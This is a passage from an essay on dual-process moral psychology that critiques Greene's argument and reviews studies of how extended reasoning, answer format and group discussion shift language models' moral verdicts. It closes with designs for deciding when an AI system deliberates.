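He needs that evidence because the argument from personal force doesn't show which judgments are mistaken. Dale and Gawronski (2022) point out in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* that people might react too strongly to the pushing in the footbridge case, or too weakly to the killing in the switch case. Judith Jarvis Thomson has defended the second possibility. According to Berker, she argued in 2008 that a bystander is not permitted to turn the trolley after all. If she is right, the large majority who approve of hitting the switch are wrong, and the people who refuse to push have made no mistake.

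Greene replies that people who reason about consequences count only the deaths, so their reasoning can't be what makes them treat pushing differently. He concludes that the fault must lie with intuition. But a judgment can also go wrong by leaving out something relevant. Someone who counts only deaths will think it makes no difference whether the one person on the side track is the bystander's own child, and many people would call that a mistake.

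Utilitarians would deny that their answers leave out anything that matters, whereas hardly anyone on either side thinks that pushing matters in itself. Greene's complaint about pushing therefore has more force in an argument between the two camps. But showing that utilitarian answers come from reasoning doesn't rule out such omissions, since people can reason well from an incomplete list of what matters.

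### Problems that nobody has practised

Greene's broader argument compares the moral mind to a camera. The automatic settings work well for portraits and landscapes because the manufacturer foresaw them, but a photographer who wants to try something new has to use manual mode. He published the argument as Greene (2014), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*. Its main steps are:

1. Automatic responses can be relied on only where trial and error has shaped them, through evolution, culture or personal experience.
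2. Many important moral problems, such as global poverty and climate change, are unfamiliar, because people lack enough experience of that kind with them.
3. On unfamiliar problems, people should therefore trust conscious reasoning more than automatic responses.
4. Deontological answers come from automatic emotional responses, and utilitarian answers come from conscious reasoning.
5. On unfamiliar problems, people should therefore trust utilitarian answers more than deontological ones.

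Greene counts global warming as an "unfamiliar" problem, even though everyone has heard of it, because humanity is still on its first attempt to deal with it. He doesn't rank deliberation above intuition in general, and he thinks it's good that people don't ordinarily have to work out whether to keep a promise or look after their children.

Nearly all the experiments with moral dilemmas bear only on the claim that the two answers come from different kinds of thinking. Utilitarian answers given under time pressure and cognitive load count against it, and so does the finding that thinking about reasons makes people more sensitive to moral norms.

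Dale and Gawronski raise another difficulty, using the CNI model's separate scores for sensitivity to norms and reluctance to act. If deontological answers are those that follow norms, and emotion produces them, people should follow norms more when a dilemma involves them personally. But people were less sensitive to norms when researchers asked what they would do than when researchers asked what was acceptable.

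A deontological answer might instead express reluctance to act. This fits better, because reluctance rose when people were personally involved. But it also implies that happiness, which should weaken the horror at causing harm, would make people less reluctant. In a 2018 study, happiness made people less sensitive to norms but did not change their reluctance. Dale and Gawronski conclude that Greene would have to link emotion to reluctance to explain the first result and to norms to explain the second, which they call incoherent.

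That seems too strong. They concede that the question "would you do it?" may change more than personal involvement. Horror at one's own act and a cheerful mood are also different emotions and could affect different parts of a judgment. But the results show that "emotion versus reason" is too crude a description of the two answers.

Dale and Gawronski set aside the version of the theory that Greene now prefers, in which utilitarian answers rely on a mental model of consequences and deontological answers rely on feelings attached to acts. This version may support his moral argument better. An unfamiliar problem calls for thinking that can take account of new facts, and people can do this with a model of consequences whether they think quickly or slowly. The finding that utilitarian answers can be fast therefore weakens the argument less than it first seems to.

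De Neys's account of where intuitions come from is a greater problem for Greene's argument. If "more lives is better" comes to mind automatically because people have practised it, the utilitarian answer is also what Greene calls an automatic setting. By Greene's standard, people should then rely on it only for problems like those they practised on.

Greene has evidence linking utilitarian answers to distrust of intuition. He and Joseph Paxton found that people gave more utilitarian answers after working on trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem. However, Kahane (2014), in *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality*, notes that the effect appeared only in dilemmas where the victim would die anyway, and that many deontologists would accept the sacrifice then.

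Kahane also objects to generalising from trolley cases to morality as a whole. Utilitarianism conflicts with common intuitions about favouring one's own family, punishing people because they deserve it, and sharing things fairly, and researchers have rarely studied how people think about those conflicts. This matters a good deal for Greene's conclusion, since global poverty and climate change raise questions of that sort and have little in common with the footbridge case.

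Intuition and deliberation may also not be cleanly separated in the brain. Bammel (2024), in *Greene's dual-process moral psychology and the modularity of mind*, argues that Greene's theory presupposes separate modules, each with its own job. If the brain is better understood as a single system of changing, interacting networks, the two kinds of answer could differ only in degree. Bammel doesn't try to settle which view of the brain is right. A difference in degree would at most justify trusting deontological answers somewhat less on average.

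The rest of the argument depends on matters that dilemma experiments don't test. Trial and error can improve a moral intuition only if mistakes have consequences that discourage them. A landowner who grew rich from slavery also gained his neighbours' respect, so long experience would have strengthened his intuition that slavery was acceptable. Evolution doesn't reliably correct moral intuitions either, because it favours whatever leaves more descendants. Familiarity may therefore be necessary for a reliable intuition without being sufficient.

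The weakness of intuition on new problems doesn't show that reasoning does well on them, or that it favours utilitarian answers. Greene says that his advice holds whatever standard people use for solving a moral problem well. If so, people who care most about rights can follow it too. They could think carefully about whose rights a climate policy would violate and reach a deontological answer through deliberation.

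Caviola and Greene now accept that psychology cannot show utilitarianism to be correct. They argue only that it can cast doubt on some of the intuitions people use to reject utilitarianism. The evidence about pushing and trap doors supports this weaker claim, but only for the intuitions it concerns.

### Reasons for an answer already chosen

Deliberation can improve an answer only if it can change that answer. Kahane describes a view, which he traces to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, that moral reasoning rarely changes people's answers. On this view, people have an intuition and then rationalize it by looking for reasons to support it. Greene accuses deontological philosophers in particular of doing this. He says that when their intuitions about the loop case conflicted with the principle that one may not use a person as a means, they looked for a subtler principle that would fit those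 intuitions too.

Research by Fiery Cushman and others, which Greene cites, provides some evidence for rationalization. People's judgments followed principles such as the distinction between harming someone as a means and harming them as a side effect, but many did not know why they judged as they did. Any reasons these people gave afterward could not have been what led to their judgments.

The two-response experiments are weaker evidence of rationalization. Participants usually kept their first answer, but they would also do this if they had weighed both sides fairly and still thought it was right. The result is awkward for Greene in any case, because most of the answers they kept were utilitarian. If participants were rationalizing, they were mostly defending utilitarian answers.

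An answer can be right even if the person found the reasons for it afterwards. But if deliberation only rationalizes the first answer, it doesn't justify extra confidence in that answer. For example, if someone's first answer has a 50% chance of being right and they then rationalize it with a convincing argument, the chance is still 50%.

- If they would find one 90% of the time whether the answer was right or wrong, the chance that it is right stays at 50%.
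- If they would find one 90% of the time for a right answer but only 45% of the time for a wrong one, the chance rises to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.45), or about 67%.

Deliberation is therefore worth most to people who would have noticed if the arguments for their answer were bad.

### Where conflict and error come apart

People have no answer key for moral questions, but they might treat a feeling of conflict as a sign that their first answer is wrong. Conflict and error go together in research on logic puzzles, largely because researchers choose puzzles in which they do, but it is easy to construct one in which they don't. In the puzzle about Jo, the beer-drinking engineering student, the sample alone makes the odds 199 to 1 that Jo is a woman. If the description were 1,000 times as common among men as among women, the odds would become about 5 to 1 that Jo is a man. The stereotyped answer would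 then be right, even though it would still conflict with the sample.

Conflict can also be absent when an answer is wrong. Caviola and Greene report that saving 1,000 lives feels about as good as saving 10. A donor might receive an appeal from a project that will save 10 people and, a month later, one from an equally expensive project that will save 1,000. She might give $50 to each and be pleased both times. No other answer competes with her impulse to give, so on De Neys's model nothing would prompt her to stop and think.

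Yet if she saw the two appeals side by side, she would probably agree that the second deserved more, and she wouldn't have to be a utilitarian to think so. Her mistake is that her answers to two different questions are inconsistent, whereas psychologists measure conflict between two answers to the same question. Someone who approves of the trap door but condemns the push could also feel sure of each verdict and notice a problem only when comparing them.

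A false alarm is harder to identify, because identifying one requires some confidence that the first answer was acceptable. Greene discusses a half-brother and half-sister in Britain who met as adults and fell in love. He asks whether the law should keep them apart, supposing both have been sterilized. Someone may be inclined to leave the couple alone but also feel strong revulsion at the relationship. On Greene's account, people evolved this revulsion because the children of close relatives are more likely to have genetic diseases. This couple will have no children, so the person's conflict is real but comes from a response to a danger that is absent.

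Greene admits there could be another good objection to the relationship, so it may still be worth thinking about. Other conflicts persist because both answers are defensible. A doctor with one dose of a drug and two equally sick patients may be torn between them, but treating either would not be a mistake.

A feeling of conflict can still be a useful signal even if it misses some wrong answers and flags some acceptable ones. Suppose a person gives first answers to 100 moral questions and 20 are wrong. The person feels conflict about 12 of those 20 and about 24 of the 80 acceptable answers.

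| | Wrong first answer | Acceptable first answer | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels conflict | 12 | 24 | 33% |
| Feels none | 8 | 56 | 12.5% |

In this invented example, an answer that causes conflict is more than twice as likely to be wrong as one that doesn't. Someone who deliberates whenever they feel torn will still spend two thirds of their effort on acceptable answers and never examine 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Nobody knows the real figures for moral judgment, because researchers would first have to agree on which answers are wrong. They can more easily count inconsistencies, such as the donor's.

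Greene recommends deliberating about unfamiliar problems, and in Bammel's reading he counts almost every moral question on which people's intuitions disagree as unfamiliar. Disagreement between people could expose errors that nobody feels as a conflict, as when two people are each certain of opposite answers. It would not help the donor, since most people share her indifference to the numbers. People also can't tell from how a problem feels whether it is unfamiliar in Greene's sense. A question they have heard about for years may feel familiar even though no experience has tested their intuitions about it.

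## How extended reasoning changes the moral answers of language models

Psychologists can limit people's deliberation by hurrying or distracting them, but they cannot switch it off. They can come closer with language models, which are AI systems that answer questions by generating text, by turning off thinking mode. In this mode, a model writes out extended reasoning before it answers. It generates text in small pieces called tokens, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning can influence the answer.

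Extended reasoning in a language model resembles human deliberation only loosely. A model has no small working memory that memorizing a dot pattern could occupy, and its instant answers draw on training texts that people often wrote after long thought. An instant answer is therefore not an intuition in the sense used for people. A user or developer usually turns on a model's thinking mode, whereas people may start to deliberate because they feel torn.

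### One model, two settings

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared the moral judgments of five models with thinking on and off. Each model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, were the same in both settings. Many other studies compare a "reasoning" model with an "ordinary" one, and the two usually differ in their training as well.

Madur wrote 100 scenarios for the test:

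- 15 were trolley problems and related cases.
- 25 concerned harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.
- 20 consisted of ten cases in two wordings each.
- 30 consisted of ten cases in three versions each, which differed in details such as a person's race, age or nationality.
- 10 were current controversies, such as autonomous weapons and the editing of human embryos.

Each model judged every scenario three times in each setting, and Madur used the majority verdict. The models also labelled the ethical framework behind each answer, choosing from six options such as "utilitarian" and "deontological".

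| Model | Average reasoning with thinking on | Verdict changed | Framework label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 tokens | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 tokens | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 tokens | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 tokens | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 tokens | 9% | 15% |

The amount of reasoning in thinking mode varied widely between these models. Claude wrote about 25 words and Qwen about 2,000, counting a token as roughly three quarters of an English word. Claude's 1% is therefore weak evidence about the effect of long deliberation. Gemini's thinking cannot be turned off completely, so its 1% comes from comparing very little reasoning with somewhat more.

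Some verdicts would have changed even without extended reasoning. When a model judged each scenario three times in the same setting, its verdicts differed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. A majority vote removes only part of this variation. The framework labels varied more, on 4 to 22 scenarios, so it is unclear how many of the changed labels in the table are due to reasoning.

The labels also show little sign of a general shift towards utilitarianism. DeepSeek labelled 43% of its answers utilitarian with thinking off and 48% with it on. GPT-5.5 used both main labels slightly more often, and the other three models hardly changed. No single model's shift was statistically significant.

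### Changes on disputed cases

With thinking off, all five models agreed on 79 scenarios, including the switch case. At least one model disagreed on the other 21, which included versions of the footbridge case, torture to find a bomb, and taboo acts that harm nobody.

The five models form ten pairs. On the 21 disputed scenarios, the average number of pairs that agreed per scenario rose from 5.4 with thinking off to 6.7 with thinking on. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven (p = 0.026). Madur made about 20 comparisons and acknowledges that this result is not statistically significant after correcting for that many. The strictest common correction would require a p-value below 0.0025.

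The choice of scenarios is also a problem, because Madur picked out the 21 on which the models disagreed with thinking off. If some of that disagreement was accidental, asking again in the same setting would also have reduced it. The models started in full agreement on the other 79, so agreement there could only fall, and it did on four. The disputed scenarios gained about 27 agreeing pairs (21 × 1.3) and the others lost 16, for a net gain of about 11 pairs in 1,000. Overall agreement, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, rose only from 0.78 to 0.79.

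Most of the changes were on scenarios where the models had disagreed. The five models changed 25 verdicts in total, and only 4 of those were on the 79 scenarios where all five had agreed. That is 1% of the verdicts on those scenarios, compared with 20% on the disputed ones.

People show a similar pattern. They changed 16% of their answers in the two-response experiments, and they seem to change more often in dilemmas that divide opinion. In both people and models, though, either a good argument or chance can easily change an answer that was almost evenly balanced. Madur's design has one advantage over the two-response experiments, because the models answered in separate conversations and could not see their earlier verdicts, so they had no first answer to stay consistent with.

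Thinking mode may also have made some models more even-handed. Ten cases varied who was involved, and this changed DeepSeek's verdict in 3 of them with thinking off but only 1 with thinking on. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from 2 cases to 1, while Claude and Gemini each stayed at 1. The total improvement is four cases out of 50 (ten for each of the five models), so it needs a larger test.

### The dispute over a utilitarian turn

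Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) had reported a much larger effect. They compared two OpenAI models: o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, and GPT-4o, which does not. The reasoning model gave more utilitarian answers to the switch and footbridge cases. They asked whether models that reason better might be "more susceptible to the moral arithmetic of utilitarianism". If so, the corrective model would apply to machines too, with extended reasoning leading to answers that favor the greater good.

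The original question named the trolley problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no answer. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and then tested three new wordings. One described the situation without naming it, another asked whether the act was morally permissible, and the third swapped the order of "yes" and "no". The table shows the percentage of utilitarian answers in 100 attempts for three of the four wordings.

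| Model | Switch: original | Switch: described | Switch: permissible? | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini (ordinary) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

In the switch case, GPT-4o differed from the reasoning models mostly in how often it gave a clear answer, not in its moral judgment. Only 14% of its responses were utilitarian, far fewer than for the reasoning models, both in the original wording and when "yes" and "no" were swapped. In both versions, about 70% of its responses were refusals or gave no clear answer. When the wording didn't trigger such responses, nearly all its answers were utilitarian.

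Himmelreich also notes that GPT-4o-mini gave the utilitarian answer every time without extended reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model kept answering "yes" to the switch case even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

The footbridge results partly support Pfeffer and colleagues. When the question described the scene, the two reasoning models often approved of pushing and the two ordinary models never did. But when the question was about permissibility, o3 approved in only 9% of attempts and GPT-4o-mini in 92%. In the original wording, o3-mini refused to answer 86% of the time and o3 55%. When o3 answered clearly, its answer was "no" eight times as often as "yes".

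We can't attribute even the clearer difference in the described version to reasoning alone, because the four models also differ in size and training. Nobody tested o3 with reasoning turned off to see whether its approval would disappear.

The results also varied by date. The same version of GPT-4o gave utilitarian answers to the original switch question 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time on 14 March. Pfeffer and colleagues had found 41.5% with that version. Himmelreich suspects that the drop in March came from a change in the safety filters or other software around the model.

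### Saving the larger group

Reasoning had a clearer effect in a dilemma about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will hit one of two groups, and the model must choose which to save. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, wrote 640 versions in which the groups differed in size, age, gender, fitness or social status. They told a wide range of models either to reason step by step before choosing or to choose first and then explain.

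The models averaged 0.64 when they chose before reasoning and 0.79 when they reasoned first, on a scale from 0 (always save the one person) to 1 (always save the larger group). Samway and colleagues suggest that models that choose first rely more on associations from training, such as one between a doctor and a valuable life.

The models' reasons shifted in the other direction. Another model sorted these reasons into consequentialist ones, which appeal to results, and deontological ones. About 53% of the reasons given before a choice were consequentialist, compared with about 62% of those given after one. Egalitarian reasons, which Samway and colleagues counted as deontological, may explain the difference. Models that often appealed to the equal value of every life also tended to save the larger group. If every life counts equally, five people have a stronger claim than one, so a deontological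 premise can lead to the utilitarian answer.

The car dilemma also differs from footbridge in that the car will kill someone whichever group the model saves. Saving five people therefore doesn't require using anyone as a means, and few deontologists would object to it. The result shows that reasoning made models give more weight to the number of people saved, but it can't show that reasoning overcame a reluctance to do harm.

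Samway and colleagues also paired six reasoning models with similar ordinary ones. All six reasoning models saved the larger group more often than their partners, and most gave more consequentialist reasons. Only two pairs, both from the Qwen 3 family, compared the same model with thinking mode on and off. Turning it on raised their scores from 0.92 to 0.94 and from 0.95 to 1.00. The ordinary versions were also told to think step by step, so these small increases measure the difference between two kinds of written reasoning.

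In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 27 trolley problems, many of them deliberately absurd. With thinking turned on, the Qwen and Gemini models each pulled the lever about 7 percentage points more often. But pulling the lever isn't always the utilitarian choice. In one problem, it saves the model's supposed best friend but kills five strangers.

A few words in the prompt about what to value had a far larger effect than thinking mode. Across all the models, the share of levers pulled was 66% without such guidance, 82% when the instructions called for utilitarianism, and 31% when they called for family loyalty.

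### What a yes or no measures

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often models change their verdicts when only the way of asking changes, such as the order of the possible responses. The four reasoning models tested (o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a version of Claude with extended thinking) changed between 17% and 23% of their verdicts on 1,200 cases. QwQ-32B was the least stable, although its reasoning was full of checks and interjections such as "but wait". In models, as in people, visible hesitation therefore does not prove that a conflict has been resolved.

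Changing the format can therefore alter more verdicts than thinking mode did in Madur's study, though the two studies used different cases and models. Madur's models were more consistent when a story was only reworded, and gave matching verdicts in at least 9 of 10 pairs in both settings.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated a model's moral view from the form of its answer. The study covered ten models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which are newer than those in the other comparisons. Huang sent 1.35 million requests about 20 dilemmas, asking in some whether the model approved of an act and in others whether it opposed the same act. A model with a settled view should give opposite answers to the two questions.

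With thinking off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often failed this test. It tended to answer "no" to both questions, scoring −0.91 on a scale where −1 means it always did so. With thinking on, it scored −0.22. Claude Opus 5 improved from −0.32 to −0.04. An experimenter who asked only "Do you approve?" could have concluded that reasoning changed the models' morals, when it had mainly weakened their bias towards answering "no".

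Huang measured moral positions by asking for ratings in 24 different forms and combining them on a scale from −1 (follow the rule) to +1 (accept the harm for the greater good). Opus 5's position moved by an average of 0.06 between no reasoning and maximum reasoning. For this model at least, extended reasoning made the answers more coherent but barely changed the moral position.

Reasoning didn't remove every such bias in GPT-5.6 Luna. The model gave fairly consistent answers to the approve and oppose questions, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it still favored whichever answer affirmed the statement. This bias fell from 0.42 without reasoning to 0.22 with high reasoning effort, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

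These biases were strongest when the model's own rating of the dilemma was close to neutral. Small influences can also tip people's answers to close dilemmas, but people who hesitate usually respond more slowly and with less confidence. A model's yes or no can depend on the answer format without either of these signs.

Huang also found that models often wrote no reasoning when asked to reason. At the low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote none in 99.1% of requests and GPT-5.6 Luna wrote none in 60.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was allowed to use thousands of tokens but typically used seven. A study that finds no effect of thinking mode must therefore check that the model reasoned at all.

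The makers of the models in all these studies have since released more capable ones. The exact percentages may not hold for newer models, and the answers of a model trained to reason differently could shift in another direction.

### Discussion among copies

When several models discuss a dilemma, each has to respond to arguments it didn't write. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked two or three copies of the same model to discuss a dilemma and reach a shared judgment. After six rounds, each copy reflected privately and rated how acceptable the harmful act was, from 1 to 7. The study compared these groups with copies that worked alone. It used six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ.

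In personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone to save five, all six models rated the harm as more acceptable after discussion, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Overall, discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. For example, if 30% of ratings from single copies were above the midpoint, about 44% of ratings from groups would be. Ratings for impersonal dilemmas, such as hitting a switch, did not change significantly.

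Human groups have shown the same tendency in several experiments, but not all. The Japanese students described earlier became less willing to pull the lever after talking in small groups. In one human study that used the CNI model, groups were more sensitive to consequences and no less sensitive to norms.

Keshmirian and colleagues argue that different models shift for different reasons, with some becoming more impartial and others more willing to break norms. The evidence for this is hard to interpret because they report in the text that groups became more impartial overall, but the figures for five of the six models have the opposite sign. There is stronger evidence that the shift occurs than for any explanation of it.

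It is also unclear whether discussion caused the shift. The groups produced far more text than the single copies and had instructions to agree. A single copy that argued both sides for six rounds might have moved just as far, but the study didn't test this. Copies of one model also bring less variety to a discussion than people with different lives do.

### Does the reasoning produce the verdict?

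Researchers can read a model's reasoning, which they can't do with a person's thoughts. But a model could settle on an answer early and then write a plausible argument for it, much as people sometimes rationalise an intuition.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave six dilemmas to 13 models and collected more than 600 responses. Other models then sorted the responses using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. They placed 86% in the top two stages. By the study's estimate, about 20% of human reasoning falls in those two stages. Instructions to think step by step made no significant difference.

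Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without developing as people do. The stage scores alone are weak evidence for that. Developers train models to talk about rights, dignity and fairness, which is also the language of Kohlberg's top stages, so models would likely score high whether or not their reasoning affects their choices. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this overlap.

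The models' reasons matched their choices fairly well overall (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), but some models gave reasons from a high stage of Kohlberg's scale and then chose an action that the researchers associated with a lower stage. The gap was widest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in large models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek R1. However, assigning a stage to an action is questionable, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and people reasoning at different stages can make the same choice.

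Ding and colleagues looked for plainer contradictions, such as an explanation that argues against pulling the lever followed by the answer "yes". These appeared in 8% of responses without moral guidance and 14% when the instructions called for deontology. Some explanations cited a rule against harming innocent people, but the answer was still to sacrifice someone.

Samway and colleagues found that a model's tendency to save the larger group was more closely related to the reasons it wrote before choosing than to those it gave afterwards. This fits the idea that earlier reasoning contributes to the decision, while later explanations are partly rationalisation. But the same training could have produced both the reasons and the choice without one causing the other.

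*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested whether moral reasoning changes how two small models act. The models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3, sometimes act against their own moral judgment. Before acting, a model either reasoned about what was at stake or completed a non-moral task of the same length. Moral reasoning brought the actions of both models closer to their judgments. If a model had broken a norm in 50 of 100 cases after the non-moral task, the reported reductions would leave about 15 cases for Llama and 36 for OLMo after moral reasoning.

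Both tasks had the same length, so the extra text can't explain the difference. In experiments by Ng and colleagues, thinking about reasons likewise affected people's moral judgments without taking more time. For OLMo, naming the relevant norm alone produced about a third of the effect. Only 8% of its attempts to reason carefully finished within the 512-token limit, so most of its decisions came after an argument cut short.

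Moral reasoning can therefore change what a model does, at least in these two small models. This doesn't show that a model decides for the particular reasons it writes. Thinking about the stakes might mainly remind the model of the norm, whatever argument follows. Researchers could test this by replacing a model's argument against pushing the man with an equally long argument for pushing him, and checking whether the verdict changes.

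## Building a trigger for moral deliberation in AI systems

Since written reasoning can change what a model does, developers need a way to decide when a model should reason. Reasoning about everything is slow and expensive, but a model that never reasons may miss the cases where reasoning would have helped. In people, a sense of conflict can start deliberation. A language model has no comparable signal unless its training happened to produce one or a developer builds one.

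### Who decides now

In many products, a person chooses the reasoning setting before the model sees the question. The five models that Madur compared in April 2026 had four kinds of control. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a budget, which caps the number of reasoning tokens but doesn't make the model use them. Madur allowed 1,024 per question, and Claude used about 3% of them. GPT-5.5 had levels of effort starting at "none", and Gemini 3 Flash had levels of thinking starting at "minimal". The DeepSeek and Qwen models had an on/off switch.

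None of these settings depends on what the user asks. A user who chooses low effort gets it for a recipe and for a question about reporting a colleague to the police.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a small program called a router to send each message to either a fast model or a reasoning model. The choice depended on the type of conversation, how complex the request was, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had asked for careful thought.

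Other systems leave the choice to the model that answers. Anthropic calls this adaptive thinking. According to its documentation, Claude determines on each request whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer, given the complexity of the input. Some replies in a conversation can therefore include reasoning while others don't. Developers can still set an effort level, but it only makes the model more or less likely to think.

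Complexity is a poor guide to moral difficulty. "Should I tell my brother that his wife is having an affair?" is a short, simple question that many people would find hard, while a long question about splitting a restaurant bill may need a lot of arithmetic but no moral thought. Anthropic's examples of requests that trigger deeper reasoning are a multistep maths problem and a tricky debugging task. A model that learned when to reason deeply from such examples may or may not do so for the question about the affair.

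### Systems built with two speeds

Some researchers have built the switch as a separate component. In the best known design, SOFAI ("slow and fast AI"), developed by Francesca Rossi and colleagues at IBM and several universities since about 2021, fast solvers propose an answer from past experience. A "metacognitive" module then checks the fast solver's confidence and the remaining resources, and calls a slow solver only if the likely improvement seems to justify the extra resources. This procedure is close to a programmed version of the expected value of control.

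The researchers tested the system on finding a route across a grid in which some moves carry penalties. It relied on the slow solver at first and shifted to the fast one as it gained experience, much as De Neys thinks people turn answers they have worked out into intuitions. A 2025 version pairs a fast language model with a slower reasoning model, and its developers tested it on graph colouring and debugging code.

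A program can check whether a graph colouring breaks the rules, so the switch in that system can respond to actual failure. Nobody has a checker like that for the question about the affair, so a moral trigger has to rely on indirect signs that the first answer may be wrong.

Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan cautioned in their 2020 opinion article *Machine Thinking, Fast and Slow* that machines don't think fast and slow in the way people do, although engineers may imitate the two modes, and that the resemblance can mislead users. Someone who sees the word "thinking" on a screen may assume that the system hesitated because it noticed a moral problem, when it may only have received a long message.

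### Counting quick answers

The simplest signal of conflict comes from asking the same model the same question several times with reasoning off. Suppose a doctor asks whether to tell a patient's daughter about a hereditary disease that the patient wants to keep secret. The system collects ten quick answers and uses the share on each side in place of the strength of each intuition in De Neys's formula for uncertainty (U).

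- If six answers say "tell her" and four say "don't", U = 1 − |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.8.
- If all ten say "tell her", U = 1 − |1 − 0| = 0.

With a threshold of 0.6, the system would deliberate in the first case and answer immediately in the second. A 7-to-3 split gives exactly 0.6, which does not exceed the threshold, so only a 6-to-4 or 5-to-5 split would start deliberation.

Ten answers is a small sample, though. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and the other 40%, ten answers will split 6 to 4 or closer only about 56% of the time, so the system would skip deliberation in nearly half of such cases. A model that gives the minority answer one time in ten will still give the same answer all ten times about 35% of the time.

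Like De Neys's main formula, the count doesn't show whether the reasons on both sides are strong or weak. His weighted version wouldn't help, because shares of answers always add up to 1.

Unanimity is even harder to interpret. Suppose ten independent advisers are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If neither answer was likelier beforehand and all ten agree, the odds that they are right are about a million to one (4^10). But if the ten are copies that always give the same answer, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as for a single adviser. Copies of a model share their weights and therefore their blind spots, so their agreement mostly shows that the model is consistent.

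Madur's data illustrate this. Asked three times in the same setting, no model varied its verdict on more than 7 of the 100 scenarios, yet the models disagreed with each other on 21. Each model therefore gave the same verdict all three times on at least 14 of those 21. Three of the five models ran at a temperature of 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from the choice of each token, so their repeated answers had little chance to differ. A developer who wants to use variation between repeated answers as a signal has to raise the temperature, and some of the variation will then come only from the added randomness.

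Changing the question works better than repeating it. A system could ask the model whether it approves of telling the daughter, then whether it opposes telling her. Huang found that some models tended to say "no" to both. That pair of answers is a reason to stop and deliberate, even if the model gives each answer consistently.

### Reading the probabilities

Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If "yes" gets 0.55 and "no" gets 0.45, then U is 0.9, and the system can calculate this after a single pass. Sampling ten answers would give only a rough estimate of the same two probabilities. The gap between them is therefore a signal that takes little compute to obtain, provided the developer has access to the probabilities.

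This measure misses the same cases as repeated answers do, since both come from the same weights. Any bias towards one form of answer also distorts it. A model that leans heavily towards "no" whatever the question will show a wide gap, and so a low U, even on a dilemma it has no settled view about.

The system also has to read the probabilities at the right moment. After a page of reasoning that ends "so the doctor should tell her", the next word is almost certain, so the gap is wide even if the argument could easily have gone the other way. Leaving out a likely answer can also distort the result. If the model puts 0.8 on "it depends" and 0.1 each on "yes" and "no", a formula that compares only "yes" and "no" gives a U of 1, although the model strongly favours "it depends".

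### Asking evaluators with different training

Models with different training are less likely to share a mistake, so disagreement between them can expose errors that a single model would make without showing any doubt. Madur's average agreement on the 21 disputed scenarios implies that one model disagreed with the other four on 15 of them and that the models split 3 to 2 on the other 6. The formula gives a U of 0.4 for a 4 to 1 split and 0.8 for a 3 to 2 split, so a threshold of 0.6 would catch only 6 of the 21. To catch the rest, a developer would have to let one dissenting model out of five trigger deliberation.

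That would be sensible if the dissenter is sometimes the only model that is right. But models also differ because their makers wanted them to, and then a dissenting vote reflects a company's policy more than a difficulty in the case. All five models agreed on each of the other 79 scenarios, but they may have learned their verdicts from much the same texts, so their agreement doesn't prove the verdicts right.

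Using separate evaluators would come closer to what psychologists mean by conflict. One scores how much good an action would do, and another scores how seriously it would break a norm. In the doctor's case, warning the daughter might score 0.8 for the good it would do and 0.7 for breaking the patient's confidentiality. The two scores don't have to add up to 1, so the system can distinguish this dilemma from a case that scores 0.1 on both, which vote counts and probabilities cannot do. The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance which considerations get an evaluator. A system that has evaluators only for harm and confidentiality will not detect a conflict about fairness.

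### Learning when reasoning helps

A developer could also train a small model to predict, from the question alone, whether reasoning would improve the answer. This is straightforward in mathematics, because the developer can run thousands of problems with reasoning on and off and grade the answers.

For moral questions, the developer has to choose something else to predict. One option is whether deliberation changes the verdict. Thinking mode changed about 5% of the verdicts in Madur's study, and some of those changes were due to chance. A predictor that always predicted "no change" would therefore be right about 95% of the time but would never trigger deliberation. Another option is whether users prefer the reasoned answer. OpenAI trained its GPT-5 router partly on such preferences and on how often users switched models themselves. But a user who wants permission to do something wrong may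 well prefer the answer given without deliberation.

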